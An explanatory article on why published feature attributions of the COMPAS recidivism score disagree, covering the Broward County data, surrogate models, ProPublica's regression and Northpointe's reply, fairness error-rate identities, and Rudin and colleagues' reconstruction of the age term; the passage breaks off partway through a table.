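# Why feature attributions disagree on the COMPAS recidivism data

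## The COMPAS score, the Broward County data and what a feature attribution is

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial questionnaire and scoring program that US criminal justice agencies use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published scores, criminal records and demographic details for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Researchers have since used those records to work out which facts about a person push the score up or down.

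Published analyses of the COMPAS score disagree about which features matter most. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get one as middle-aged defendants, after adjustment for prior crimes, race and sex. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) ranked age and the number of prior offences as the two most important features. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, also found that age was important, but found only a weak dependence on criminal history. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, gave race the largest average share, about four times that of prior offences, even though the score does not take race as an input. All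 four analyses used records from the same county, but they measured different things, so their results could differ this much without anyone having miscalculated.

### The tool and its ten-point scale

Northpointe developed COMPAS in 1998 and merged with other justice-software firms in 2017 to form Equivant, which offers the tool as part of its Northpointe Suite. The US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs keeps a state-by-state table of risk assessments. As of May 2026, the table listed Michigan, Wisconsin and Wyoming as using COMPAS in prisons and for release decisions, parole and probation. New Mexico used it in prisons and for probation, New York for probation, South Carolina for parole, and Washington DC in jail. The table also listed a pretrial version under California, Louisiana and New York.

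The table is a rough guide to current use. Its entries come from state agencies, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance, which presents the table on its *Risk Assessment Landscape* page, asks readers to report anything missing or out of date. The Florida row has no data, so the table doesn't show whether Broward County still uses the tool.

An assessment starts with a questionnaire, which has 137 variables according to Rudin and colleagues. Some concern the defendant's criminal record, and others concern schooling, work or drug use. Software turns the answers into a raw score, which has no natural unit, and then converts that score into a decile from 1 to 10. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the company set the deciles by ranking the raw scores of a norm group (a reference sample of offenders) and dividing them into ten parts of roughly equal size. A defendant's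 decile is the part that contains their raw score. A decile of 4 therefore means that about 30 percent of the norm group fall in lower deciles and about 60 percent in higher ones. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

The decile is therefore a relative measure, and the same raw score can land in different deciles depending on which of eight norm groups an agency chooses. The groups differ by sex and by setting. The middle deciles also cover narrow ranges of raw scores. In the manual's composite norm group of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism run from −2.84 to 1.87, with decile 4 ending at −0.4 and decile 5 at −0.2. A person at −0.45 is rated low risk and a person at −0.35 medium risk. This small difference matters because ProPublica and Mase and colleagues both reduced the score to a yes-or-no variable that separates deciles 1 to 4 from deciles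 5 to 10. They explain only which side of that cut-off a defendant fell on, so a defendant just above it counts the same as one in decile 10.

### The Broward County records

ProPublica got the scores through a public records request to the county sheriff, then matched them by name and date of birth to the county clerk's criminal records through 1 April 2016. Each pretrial defendant had at least three scores, which rated the risk of general recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. Attribution studies deal mostly with the general recidivism score. Anyone can download the files from ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. Most people use the file with two years of follow-up, which has 7,214 rows, one per defendant, and 53 columns, according to *Predicting Crime*.

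Models use only a few of those columns as features, or input variables. The usual ones are age, sex, race, the degree of the charge (felony or misdemeanour) and the number of prior offences. This last column, priors_count, runs from 0 to 38 according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). Some researchers add three separate counts of juvenile offences, or the length of the defendant's stay in jail. Mase and colleagues used five features, *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* used eight, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), whose benchmark comes up often in this literature, used seven.

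The number of people varies too, depending on which rows the researchers dropped.

| People | Who they are |
|---|---|
| 18,610 | Everyone with a Broward County COMPAS score from 2013 or 2014 |
| 11,757 | Those with a score from the pretrial stage |
| 7,214 | Those with two years of follow-up |
| 6,172 | Those who also passed ProPublica's check on the matching of scores to charges |
| 5,278 | The Black (3,175) and White (2,103) defendants among the 6,172 |
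| 4,937 | The benchmark of Krishna and colleagues |

A check on dates removes about a thousand people. Responsibly's *Demo*, a public re-run of the analysis, explains that if the charge date was more than 30 days from the arrest, the file probably had the wrong offence for that person. The figure of 5,278 comes from analyses that compare only two groups. The figure of 4,937 is probably the training set left after the usual split into training and test data, since it is four fifths of 6,172, rounded down.

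*Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) uses a different sample, with 5,334 Black and White defendants. It includes more Black and fewer White people than the sample of 5,278, so neither sample contains the other. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing mistake in the construction of the two-year data.

These differences are too small to make race the leading feature instead of age, but they change the starting point for any method that compares each person with the average. In the full file of 7,214 people, 46 percent have a medium or high score, compared with 49 percent of the Black and White defendants in it.

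### Two targets, and models that stand in for COMPAS

A target is what a model learns to predict. Criminal Justice Datasheets, a project that documents datasets of this kind, identifies two targets in these records. One is the COMPAS score, which the software produced on the day of the assessment. The other is the re-arrest label, a column called two_year_recid that records whether a defendant faced a new charge within two years. A model trained on the score imitates COMPAS, while one trained on the re-arrest label does the same job as COMPAS but may do it quite differently.

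Models that predict the COMPAS score and models that predict a new charge are easy to confuse, because machine-learning papers call both "COMPAS" and the two targets have similar totals. Of the 7,214 people, 3,317 had a medium or high score and 3,251 had a new charge within two years. But ProPublica's counts show that 1,282 people had a medium or high score and no new charge, while 1,216 had a low score and a new charge. The two labels disagree for 35 percent of defendants, and their correlation is only 0.30, so there is no reason to expect the same features to be the best predictors of both.

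Even a study that picks the score as its target usually has no access to COMPAS. The usual way to explain a model is to change an input, such as the defendant's age, and see how the output changes. Outsiders can't do this with COMPAS because its formula is secret, and they also lack most of the inputs. Rudin and colleagues could compute all four questionnaire items on criminal involvement that are used in the general recidivism score, but none of the twelve on education and work or the ten on substance abuse.

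Researchers instead train a surrogate model to reproduce the recorded scores from the public columns, then explain the surrogate. Krishna and colleagues trained four: a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees. Their seven features included race, which COMPAS does not use, and the re-arrest label, which nobody could have known on the day of the assessment. If the surrogate relies on these two features, an attribution method will assign them some credit. That credit cannot describe how Northpointe's software arrived at a score, even if it describes the surrogate accurately.

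Leaving out such features would not remove the problem. Rudin and colleagues point out that if age correlates with answers to the missing survey questions, a surrogate will use age to make up for them, making age look more important, or important in a different way, than it is inside COMPAS. A surrogate can match the scores closely and still compute them differently. So nearly every published "explanation of COMPAS" explains a surrogate that gives similar scores. One exception is the work of Mase and colleagues, who used the recorded scores directly and trained no surrogate. This avoids the question of whether a surrogate is faithful to COMPAS, but it also means that their numbers describe a pattern in the data and not the workings of any model.

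### How age, prior offences and race overlap

If the features were unrelated, most of these choices would matter much less. In the Broward County records they overlap heavily.

Older defendants have had more time to collect a record. A defendant of 50 has had about thirty more years to do so than a defendant of 20. A long record goes with a higher COMPAS score, but so does youth, so people with many prior offences are often at an age that lowers their score. If a model leaves out age, the prior-offence count will tend to look weaker than it should, because it then also stands for being older. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables carry information about which others, to the data and found that both age group and sex were linked to the prior-offence count.

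Race is correlated with both age and prior offences. Rudin and colleagues report a median age at assessment of 27 for African-American defendants and 33 for Caucasian defendants. African-American defendants also tend to have longer criminal histories, despite having had less time to acquire them. Both differences tend to raise their scores. Race is therefore informative about the score even if the software never uses it as an input, and age and prior offences are proxies for race, meaning that they carry information about it. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* ranked five features by their strength as proxies, with the re-arrest label as the target, and found that prior offences and age were the strongest.

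Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it marked as risky, was still about ten percentage points higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants.

ProPublica's counts also show that race is more closely associated with the COMPAS score than with re-arrest. Among defendants with two years of follow-up, 59 percent of Black defendants had a medium or high score and 51 percent had a new charge, compared with 35 and 39 percent of White defendants. The correlation with race is 0.24 for the score and 0.12 for re-arrest, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. One would therefore expect an attribution to race to be about twice as large for the score as for the re-arrest label. Mase and colleagues found close to this ratio, with average attributions of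 0.067 for the score and 0.032 for re-arrest among Black defendants, and −0.101 and −0.048 among White defendants.

The way researchers record a feature can also shift credit between features. Mase and colleagues, following ProPublica, sorted age into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The median Black defendant is 27 and the median White defendant is 33, so both fall in the middle band and the age variable does not distinguish them. Race partly does, so it can receive some of the credit that exact age would have received. Measuring how much would require rerunning the analysis with age in years.

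### What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a number representing how much one feature contributed to a model's prediction about a person, or to its predictions overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surrogate model gives a 22-year-old man with three prior offences a 70 percent chance of a medium or high score, while the average defendant's chance is 46 percent. An attribution method divides the 24-point difference among the features, perhaps 15 points for his age, 8 for his record and 1 for his sex. A feature that lowered the prediction can get a negative number. Methods differ in how they divide the difference, and one well-known family uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result.

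This kind of attribution is local, meaning it explains the model's prediction for one person. A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. The two can highlight different features and both be correct. For example, age may account for almost all of a model's prediction for a 19-year-old with a clean record, while prior offences account for almost all of the same model's prediction for a 45-year-old with twenty priors. The most important feature overall then depends on how many people of each kind are in the data.

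The result also depends on how the local attributions are combined into a global one. For the COMPAS score, Mase and colleagues found that the attribution to race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one. The average over all 5,278 people is almost exactly zero because the positive and negative values cancel. The average of the absolute values is about 0.08, or eight percentage points per person. A reader who saw only the first average would conclude that race made no difference.

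The last choice is the baseline, the reference person or average with which a method compares each defendant. The invented 22-year-old's age contributes 15 points when the baseline is the average defendant, but nothing when it is another 22-year-old, because the two don't differ in age and any gap between them must be attributed to other features. Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions, and published rankings of features often don't indicate which comparison was intended.

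To compare two attributions on these data, we need to know which model each one is about, what that model predicts, and with whom or what the method compares each defendant. The conflicting results look less contradictory once we know these details. ProPublica's figure for age comes from its own logistic regression, which predicts whether a score is above low, and it compares defendants under 25 with those aged 25 to 45. Mase and colleagues attribute a large share to race using the same cut-off but no model, and they compare each defendant with the average score of all Black and White defendants in the sample. Rudin and colleagues worked with the raw score, estimated the part that age contributes and subtracted it. They describe the dependence on criminal history as weak in the sense that prior offences and related records predicted the remainder poorly.

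## ProPublica's race coefficient and Northpointe's reply

In May 2016 ProPublica published the first feature attribution of the COMPAS score, although it did not use that term. Its reporters fitted a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to the recorded scores and looked at the weight on each feature. They argued that COMPAS is biased against Black defendants, citing the weight on race and a count of the score's mistakes. Northpointe and a group of criminologists disputed both pieces of evidence in the same year, using the same records.

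### The regression

ProPublica's model predicted whether a defendant's general recidivism score was medium or high rather than low. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores together because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. The model covered 6,172 defendants, and its features were age band, race, sex, number of prior offences, degree of the charge and the re-arrest label. The re-arrest label postdates the assessment, but ProPublica included it so that the race coefficient would not simply reflect the higher re-arrest rate among Black defendants.

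| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 | 3.70 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 | 0.26 |
| Black (compared with White) | 0.477 | 1.61 |
| Hispanic (compared with White) | −0.428 | 0.65 |
| Female | 0.221 | 1.25 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| Misdemeanour (compared with felony) | −0.311 | 0.73 |
| New charge within two years | 0.686 | 1.99 |
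| Constant | −1.526 | |

The coefficients are in log-odds, so each one multiplies the odds of a higher score by the figure in the last column. The odds are the chance of getting a higher score divided by the chance of not getting one. The model had three more race categories. One of them, Native American, has a coefficient of 1.394, larger than the one for youth, but the sample includes only 11 Native Americans, according to Responsibly.

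ProPublica's regression can support either age or prior offences as the most predictive factor, depending on how the coefficients are compared. ProPublica named age, but the coefficient for prior offences is for a single offence. Five offences add 1.345, slightly more than being under 25 does, and some defendants have more than thirty. *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a public rerun of the regression by the University of California, Berkeley, D-Lab, also gives each coefficient divided by its standard error, a measure of how clearly the coefficient differs from zero. On that measure, prior offences come first at 24.2, ahead of being under 25 at 17.2 and being Black at 6.9.

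The order changes again for individuals. For a Black man of 22 with three priors, compared with a White man of 30 with none, age adds 1.308 to the log-odds, priors add 0.807 and race adds 0.477. For a Black man of 30 with ten priors, compared with the same White man, priors add 2.69, race again adds 0.477 and age adds nothing.

ProPublica fitted the same kind of model to the separate COMPAS score for violent recidivism, using data on 4,020 defendants. The coefficient for being under 25 rose to 3.146, the coefficient for each prior fell to 0.138, and the coefficient for women changed sign, from 0.221 to −0.729. Attributions for one COMPAS score are therefore unreliable for another.

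### From 0.477 to "45 percent more likely"

The regression's best-known figure is that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. Calculating it from the race coefficient requires a baseline defendant. With every feature at its reference value, this is a White man between 25 and 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no new charge in the next two years.

His log-odds are the constant, −1.526, so his odds are e^−1.526 = 0.217 and his probability is 0.217/1.217 = 17.9 percent. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the log-odds are −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049, the odds are 0.350 and the probability is 25.9 percent. Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45. D-Lab reaches the same number with a formula that converts an odds ratio into a ratio of probabilities, also using the constant as the starting risk.

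The 45 percent belongs to that one pair of men. Other pairs, worked out from the same coefficients, give other figures.

| Men with a felony charge and no new charge | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45, no priors | 5.3% | 8.3% | 1.56 |
| 25 to 45, no priors | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 |
| 25 to 45, five priors | 45.5% | 57.3% | 1.26 |
| Under 25, five priors | 75.5% | 83.3% | 1.10 |

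The odds ratio is 1.61 in every row only because the model has a single race coefficient for everybody. ProPublica did not test whether the gap was wider for some records than for others. The 77 percent it reported for the violent score has the same limitation. For that score, the reference man's chance of a higher score is just under 10 percent.

"Holding priors constant" describes arithmetic on the fitted model. If a Black and a White defendant each have three priors, those priors add 0.807 to the log-odds for both, so they cancel and leave the race coefficient of 0.477. Nobody observed the same person with a different race, and the model would produce this coefficient even if few defendants had a close match in the other group. The model also gives each prior the same weight, so the first raises the log-odds as much as the twentieth.

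The regression also controls only for the variables it includes. Two men with three priors each may have given quite different answers about work, schooling or drugs, which COMPAS counts and the regression omits. The broad age bands may also have caused the regression to attribute some of the effect of age to race, and critics later objected that it assumed a straight-line effect of age, which may not be true of COMPAS.

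Since race is not an input to COMPAS, the coefficient has to come from routes like these. ProPublica's test found an association between race and the score that the other columns do not account for. *Machine Bias*, its article for general readers, overstates this by saying that the test "isolated the effect of race". Race may also affect a person's record, so whether to hold priors constant at all is a causal question, and a regression table is not enough to answer it.

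### The unequal error rates

ProPublica reached its other finding without a regression. It sorted the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up by whether they got a medium or high score and whether they had a new charge, and compared the mistakes in each group.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New charge within two years | 51.4% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39.4% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
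| False negative rate | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |

Among people with no new charge, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher score. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new charge who had a low score. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a higher score who had a new charge.

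In its general answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45 percent of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23 percent of White ones. Those figures are false positive rates, which give the share of defendants without a new charge who had received a higher score. ProPublica's sentence instead describes the share of higher-scored defendants who had no new charge. That share was 37 percent for Black defendants and slightly higher, at 41 percent, for White defendants.

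In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) split the defendants by number of priors and found that the false positive gap persisted among people with short records, including those whose current charge was only a misdemeanour. She then took the people with no new charge and ran a regression to predict which of them had a higher score. With race as the only feature, its coefficient was 0.976. This follows directly from ProPublica's two false positive rates, since the odds of a higher score were 0.813 for Black defendants and 0.306 for White ones, and 0.976 is the logarithm of their ratio, 2.65. When she added age in years, sex, priors and charge degree, the coefficient fell to 0.547, an odds ratio of about 1.7. The recorded differences between the groups seem to explain a good part of the gap and leave a good part unexplained. Because she used age in years,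 ProPublica's broad age bands are also unlikely to fully explain its own race coefficient.

### Northpointe's reply

William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan wrote Northpointe's 37-page reply in 2016. They argued that an unbiased scoring rule will produce unequal false positive rates when the groups have different distributions of scores. They preferred to test for predictive parity, which means that people marked as higher risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. Chouldechova reports that they showed COMPAS meets this test at the cut-offs of interest. In ProPublica's own counts, that rate, the positive predictive value (PPV), is 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. This is close to parity, and the small difference goes against the idea that a higher score is less deserved when the defendant is Black.

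Northpointe also complained that merging medium with high scores had inflated the false positive rates. Merging did inflate them for both groups, but the relative gap between the groups grows when only high scores count. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* put the ratio of the two groups' rates at three to one in that case.

Northpointe called ProPublica's regressions "reverse" regressions, because they go from re-arrest back to the score, and said they were misspecified. It also said that ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted the ratios of probabilities. ProPublica answered that it had never tried to predict who would reoffend, only to see whether race was associated with a higher score, other things being equal. It did not defend the calculation. D-Lab's rerun shows that the arithmetic is correct for the reference man, so "miscalculated" seems wrong if it refers to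 that step. "Misinterpreted" is fairer, since ProPublica presented one man's ratio as a fact about Black defendants in general.

### The criminologists' test

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published the most detailed independent defence of COMPAS, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They limited their analysis to the 5,278 Black and White defendants and tested whether Black and White defendants in the same COMPAS decile were equally likely to be re-arrested. Testing standards in education and psychology use this kind of comparison to define predictive bias.

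Their first measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later arrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with 0.5 being chance. It was 0.69 for White defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. ProPublica had also found little difference with a similar measure, 62.5 percent for White and 62.3 percent for Black defendants, so neither side thought COMPAS ranked one group much better than the other.

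They also compared re-arrest rates at each level of risk:

| COMPAS level | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The six-point gap at the low level may partly reflect differences in scores within that level. In Responsibly's counts, 43 percent of low-scoring White defendants are in decile 1, compared with 27 percent of low-scoring Black defendants.

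Finally, Flores and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted re-arrest, whereas ProPublica's had predicted the COMPAS score. Controlling for age and sex, the odds of re-arrest for Black defendants were 1.45 times those for White defendants. (This figure is unrelated to ProPublica's 45 percent, which comes from a ratio of probabilities of getting a higher score.) Adding the COMPAS decile to the model reduced the odds ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. Allowing the decile's effect to differ by race did not improve the model. Flores and colleagues concluded that a COMPAS score means roughly the same thing regardless of the defendant's race.

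That is a reasonable reading of their numbers for race, but not for sex. In the same model, women's odds of re-arrest were 0.61 times those of men with the same decile score, so the score overstated women's risk. ProPublica had found the same pattern in its regression, which predicted the score instead of re-arrest and had a positive coefficient for women.

Several of their other objections vary more in strength. They were right to criticize ProPublica's claim that the score works differently by race over time, which relied on p-values of just under 0.058 in a sample of more than 10,000 people. They also said that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for pretrial defendants. That objection applies as much to Broward County as to ProPublica's study, since the county used the tool mainly for pretrial release decisions. When they recalculated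 the error rates with only high scores counted as risky, they got false positive rates of 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for White defendants, which supports ProPublica's finding.

Like Northpointe, Flores and colleagues objected to predicting a score from a later re-arrest, and suggested that ProPublica had its variables the wrong way round. A regression can describe a pattern in either direction, so the order in time is less of a problem than the opposite impressions the two directions give here. When the outcome is used to predict the score, COMPAS looks harsh on Black defendants. Among defendants with a new charge, 72 percent of Black and 52 percent of White defendants had a higher score, as did 45 and 23 percent of those without one. When the score is used to predict the outcome, COMPAS looks slightly lenient on Black defendants. Among defendants with a higher score, 63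 percent of Black and 59 percent of White defendants had a new charge, as did 35 and 29 percent of those with a low score.

All four comparisons are correct. The score and the re-arrest label are only loosely related, so even among people who had a new charge, ages and records still differ by race on average and still affect scores. Controlling for re-arrest, as ProPublica did, therefore removes only part of the difference between the groups. We should expect an imperfect score to produce some positive race coefficient even if each decile carries the same risk for everyone.

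The criminologists' regression has a similar weakness as evidence about whether a score depends on race. A score that explicitly and accurately used race would pass their test, because race would add nothing to the model once the score was included.

### Why both sides' error figures can be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sets of error figures are arithmetically related. Let p be the share of a group with a new charge, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates.

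Suppose the group has N people. Then Np of them had a new charge, and Np × (1 − FNR) of those also had a higher score. These are the true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so multiplying by that fraction gives the number of false positives. Dividing the result by N(1 − p), the number of people without a new charge, gives the false positive rate:

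FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts give these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product, the FPR | 0.448 | 0.235 |

The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for White defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in re-arrest rates, 1.38 from the higher share of Black reoffenders whom the score flags, and 0.85 from the slightly better PPV for Black defendants.

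If the two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Mase and colleagues note that the exceptions are trivial or unusual, such as a score that is never wrong. So Northpointe could report near-equal predictive values and ProPublica could report very unequal error rates from the same table without either making a mistake. The counts come from the two-year file in which Barenstein found an error, but the identity holds for any counts.

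It also shows what closing the gap would require. If Black defendants had the same PPV and FNR as White defendants, their false positive rate would still be 38 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for White defendants. To bring it down to 23.5 percent at that PPV, the score would have to miss about 68 percent of the Black defendants who went on to have a new charge. Equalising both error rates would instead mean giving up predictive parity, so that a higher score would mean a 70 percent chance of a new charge for a Black defendant and a 59 percent chance for a White one.

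ProPublica thought the likelihood ratio avoided the problem. This ratio divides the share of reoffenders who got a higher score by the share of non-reoffenders who did, and it was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black one, but in its own table, 59 percent of higher-scoring White defendants reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black ones. The likelihood ratio measures how far a higher score raises the odds of reoffending above the group's starting odds. Those were 0.649 for White defendants and 1.059 for Black defendants, so the odds given a higher score were 1.45 (0.649 × 2.23) and 1.70 (1.059 × 1.61). If PPVs are equal and starting odds are not, the likelihood ratios have to differ, so the difference reflects the same constraint and isn't independent evidence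 of bias.

The identity doesn't settle which quantity ought to be equal. Northpointe dismissed the error rates as being of no practical use to people who work in criminal justice, since a judge knows the score but cannot know who will reoffend. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. Chouldechova calculates the effect on defendants. If a higher score brings a harsher penalty, the average extra penalty for Black defendants who do not reoffend is the difference between the penalties times the difference between the false positive rates. With a hypothetical penalty of one more year in jail, that comes to about two and a half months. The philosopher Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, denies that equal false positive rates are a measure of fairness. If he is right, unequal rates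 do not by themselves make a score unfair.

### An error gap without dependence on race, and the reverse

The error rates can't show what the score depends on, because any procedure that gave the same people the same scores would have the same error rates. A race coefficient describes how the score varies with race when certain other features are held fixed. A score can have unequal error rates across racial groups without a nonzero race coefficient, or the reverse.

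The age-only rule that Rudin and colleagues tried has a race coefficient of zero among people of the same age, yet its false positive rate is higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. Conversely, Chouldechova points out that an agency could bring the error rates closer together by setting a different cut-off for each group. The risk label would then depend on race by design, but its error-rate gap could be close to zero.

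## Reconstructing the COMPAS formula from outside

ProPublica's regression describes how COMPAS scores vary with a few public columns, but it does not recover the formula behind them. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct that formula, first in a 2018 preprint and then in a revised article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2020. They checked an equation from Northpointe's manual against the Broward County scores. The scores did not fit the equation, but the pattern of the mismatch let the researchers estimate how COMPAS depends on age. They had much less success with criminal history and race, because outsiders can see only some of the answers that go into the score.

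### The printed formula

The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* contains this equation for the violent recidivism score:

violent score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each w is a separate weight. Northpointe based the weights on how strongly each input predicted new violent offences in its study data, but the guide does not give their values. The minus signs mean that the score falls with age and is lower for people who were first arrested at an older age. The other three inputs are subscales, which are scores that the software calculates from groups of questionnaire items.

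An example in the guide shows how much current age and age at first arrest matter. A hypothetical 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, has enough violent arrests to be in the top decile for history of violence, but his violent recidivism score is only in decile 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be in decile 8.

The guide describes the general recidivism score in words, as consisting mainly of prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Age is not on that list. Rudin and colleagues interpreted the documentation to mean that the general score is also a weighted sum of the two ages and some subscales. They then counted how many of each subscale's questionnaire items they could work out from public records.

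| Subscale | Items outsiders can compute | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

Each score therefore uses 26 items besides the two ages. Outsiders have 11 of the 26 for the violent score but only 4 for the general score, which most attribution studies explain. Those four are the numbers of arrests, jail sentences of at least 30 days, prison commitments and probation sentences. The 22 missing items cover topics such as school grades, employment, and treatment for alcohol or drugs.

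### Why the lowest scores should reveal the age term

Rudin and colleagues' method avoids the missing items by looking at people for whom they should not matter. In the printed formula, the subscales can only raise a score. A 30-year-old with no record, no problems in the survey answers and a first arrest at 30 has nothing added, so that person should have the lowest score possible at that age. The same holds at every other age. On a plot of scores against age, the lower edge of the points should therefore show how much age alone contributes to the score.

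In symbols, suppose that

score = f(age) + g(age at first arrest) + subscale terms

and that no subscale term is ever negative. For someone with subscale terms of zero and a first arrest at their current age, the score is f(age) + g(age). If both functions are straight lines, as in the printed equation, their sum is a straight line too, and its slope is the sum of the two age weights.

This reasoning holds only if the inputs contribute separately, so that, for example, a prior arrest adds as much to the score at age 20 as at 50. It also requires that nothing except the two ages can lower the score, and that at most ages the data include at least one person whose other inputs add nothing to it. Rudin and colleagues could only partly check the last condition. At most ages they found people with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one, but they could not see those people's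 survey answers. They thought some of these people would have the least risky answer to every question, since many of the questions are about ordinary things, such as whether the person has a job.

The bottom edge was bent. Rudin and colleagues first fitted a smooth curve to it and removed fewer than ten people whose scores were more than 0.05 points below the curve, because they assumed these people's recorded ages were wrong. They then fitted three connected straight lines to the scores of 100 people with no known criminal involvement.

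| Age | Change in general score per year | Lowest score on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | −0.056 | −1.30 at age 20 |
| 33 to 50 | −0.033 | −2.28 at age 40 |
| Over 50 | −0.021 | −2.79 at age 60 |

The preprint has almost the same slopes, with −0.032 for the middle segment. Ageing by ten years lowers the score by more than half a point for a young adult and by about a fifth of a point for someone over 50. Between ages 20 and 60, the score drops by 1.5 points, roughly a third of the range of raw scores in the manual's composite norm group.

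Age alone would not make anyone medium risk in that norm group, where the medium range starts just above −0.4. But it determines how much else a person needs to get there. A 20-year-old on the line needs 0.9 points from a criminal record and survey answers, and a 50-year-old needs 2.2. (Broward County may have used a different norm group, with other cut-offs.)

The line for the violent score has four segments and is much steeper at the start. It falls by 0.205 points a year until about age 22, then by 0.070 until about 35, 0.040 until about 48 and 0.026 after that. It falls about as much between 18 and 22 as over the following eleven years. This may be why the coefficient for being under 25 was so much larger in ProPublica's regression for the violent score.

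### Whether the bend is real

The data include more young people, and a larger group tends to contain more extreme values. That alone could pull the edge down at young ages and distort its shape. Rudin and colleagues tested this by taking at most 150 people of each age, and the curve hardly changed.

Another possibility is that the people on the edge have points from survey answers that outsiders can't see, so the true line is lower. These hidden points would produce the bend only if they varied smoothly with age. At many ages, several people also had exactly the same lowest score, up to six for the general score. Such ties are expected if their scores depend only on age, but people with various hidden problems usually wouldn't tie. The bend is therefore convincing, though its exact position is less so.

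The edge gives only the sum of the two age terms, current age and age at first arrest, because nearly everyone on it was first arrested at their current age. This weakness matters more for the later steps. If age at first arrest has a weight of −b, subtracting the line from the score of a 40-year-old first arrested at 20 leaves 20 × b points that have nothing to do with the subscales. Rudin and colleagues plotted scores against age at first arrest and found no similar edge, so they treated the line as the effect of current age.

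### What was left after subtracting age

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age line from each person's general score and looked for a pattern in the remainder. They found no clear relationship with the number of prior charges, and no smooth bottom edge for either prior charges or the simple sum of the four criminal involvement items.

The formula might combine those items in a more complicated way, so they also tried to predict the remainder with machine-learning models that can fit complex patterns (random forests, boosted decision trees and support vector machines). The models predicted the remainder much less accurately than they predicted the original score. Rudin and colleagues concluded that the general score depends heavily on age and seems to depend only weakly on criminal history.

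They learned more about the violent score. After they subtracted its age line, the remainder had a sharp lower edge when plotted against the sum of the violence items, which suggests that this subscale adds points roughly as the manual describes. But the subscale contributed little. Removing the age line made the boosted trees' predictions considerably worse, and also removing the violence term made little further difference. This fits the manual's example of the 51-year-old with a violent past and a low score.

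The tests for race used the same remainder. Rudin and colleagues expected the missing answers on work, education and drugs to be highly correlated with race, so if those answers accounted for much of the remainder, adding race to a model should have helped to predict the remainder. The table gives each model's root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of its mistakes in raw-score points. It also shows the earlier check for any remaining effect of age.

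| Model | Without race | With race | Without age | With age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.562 |
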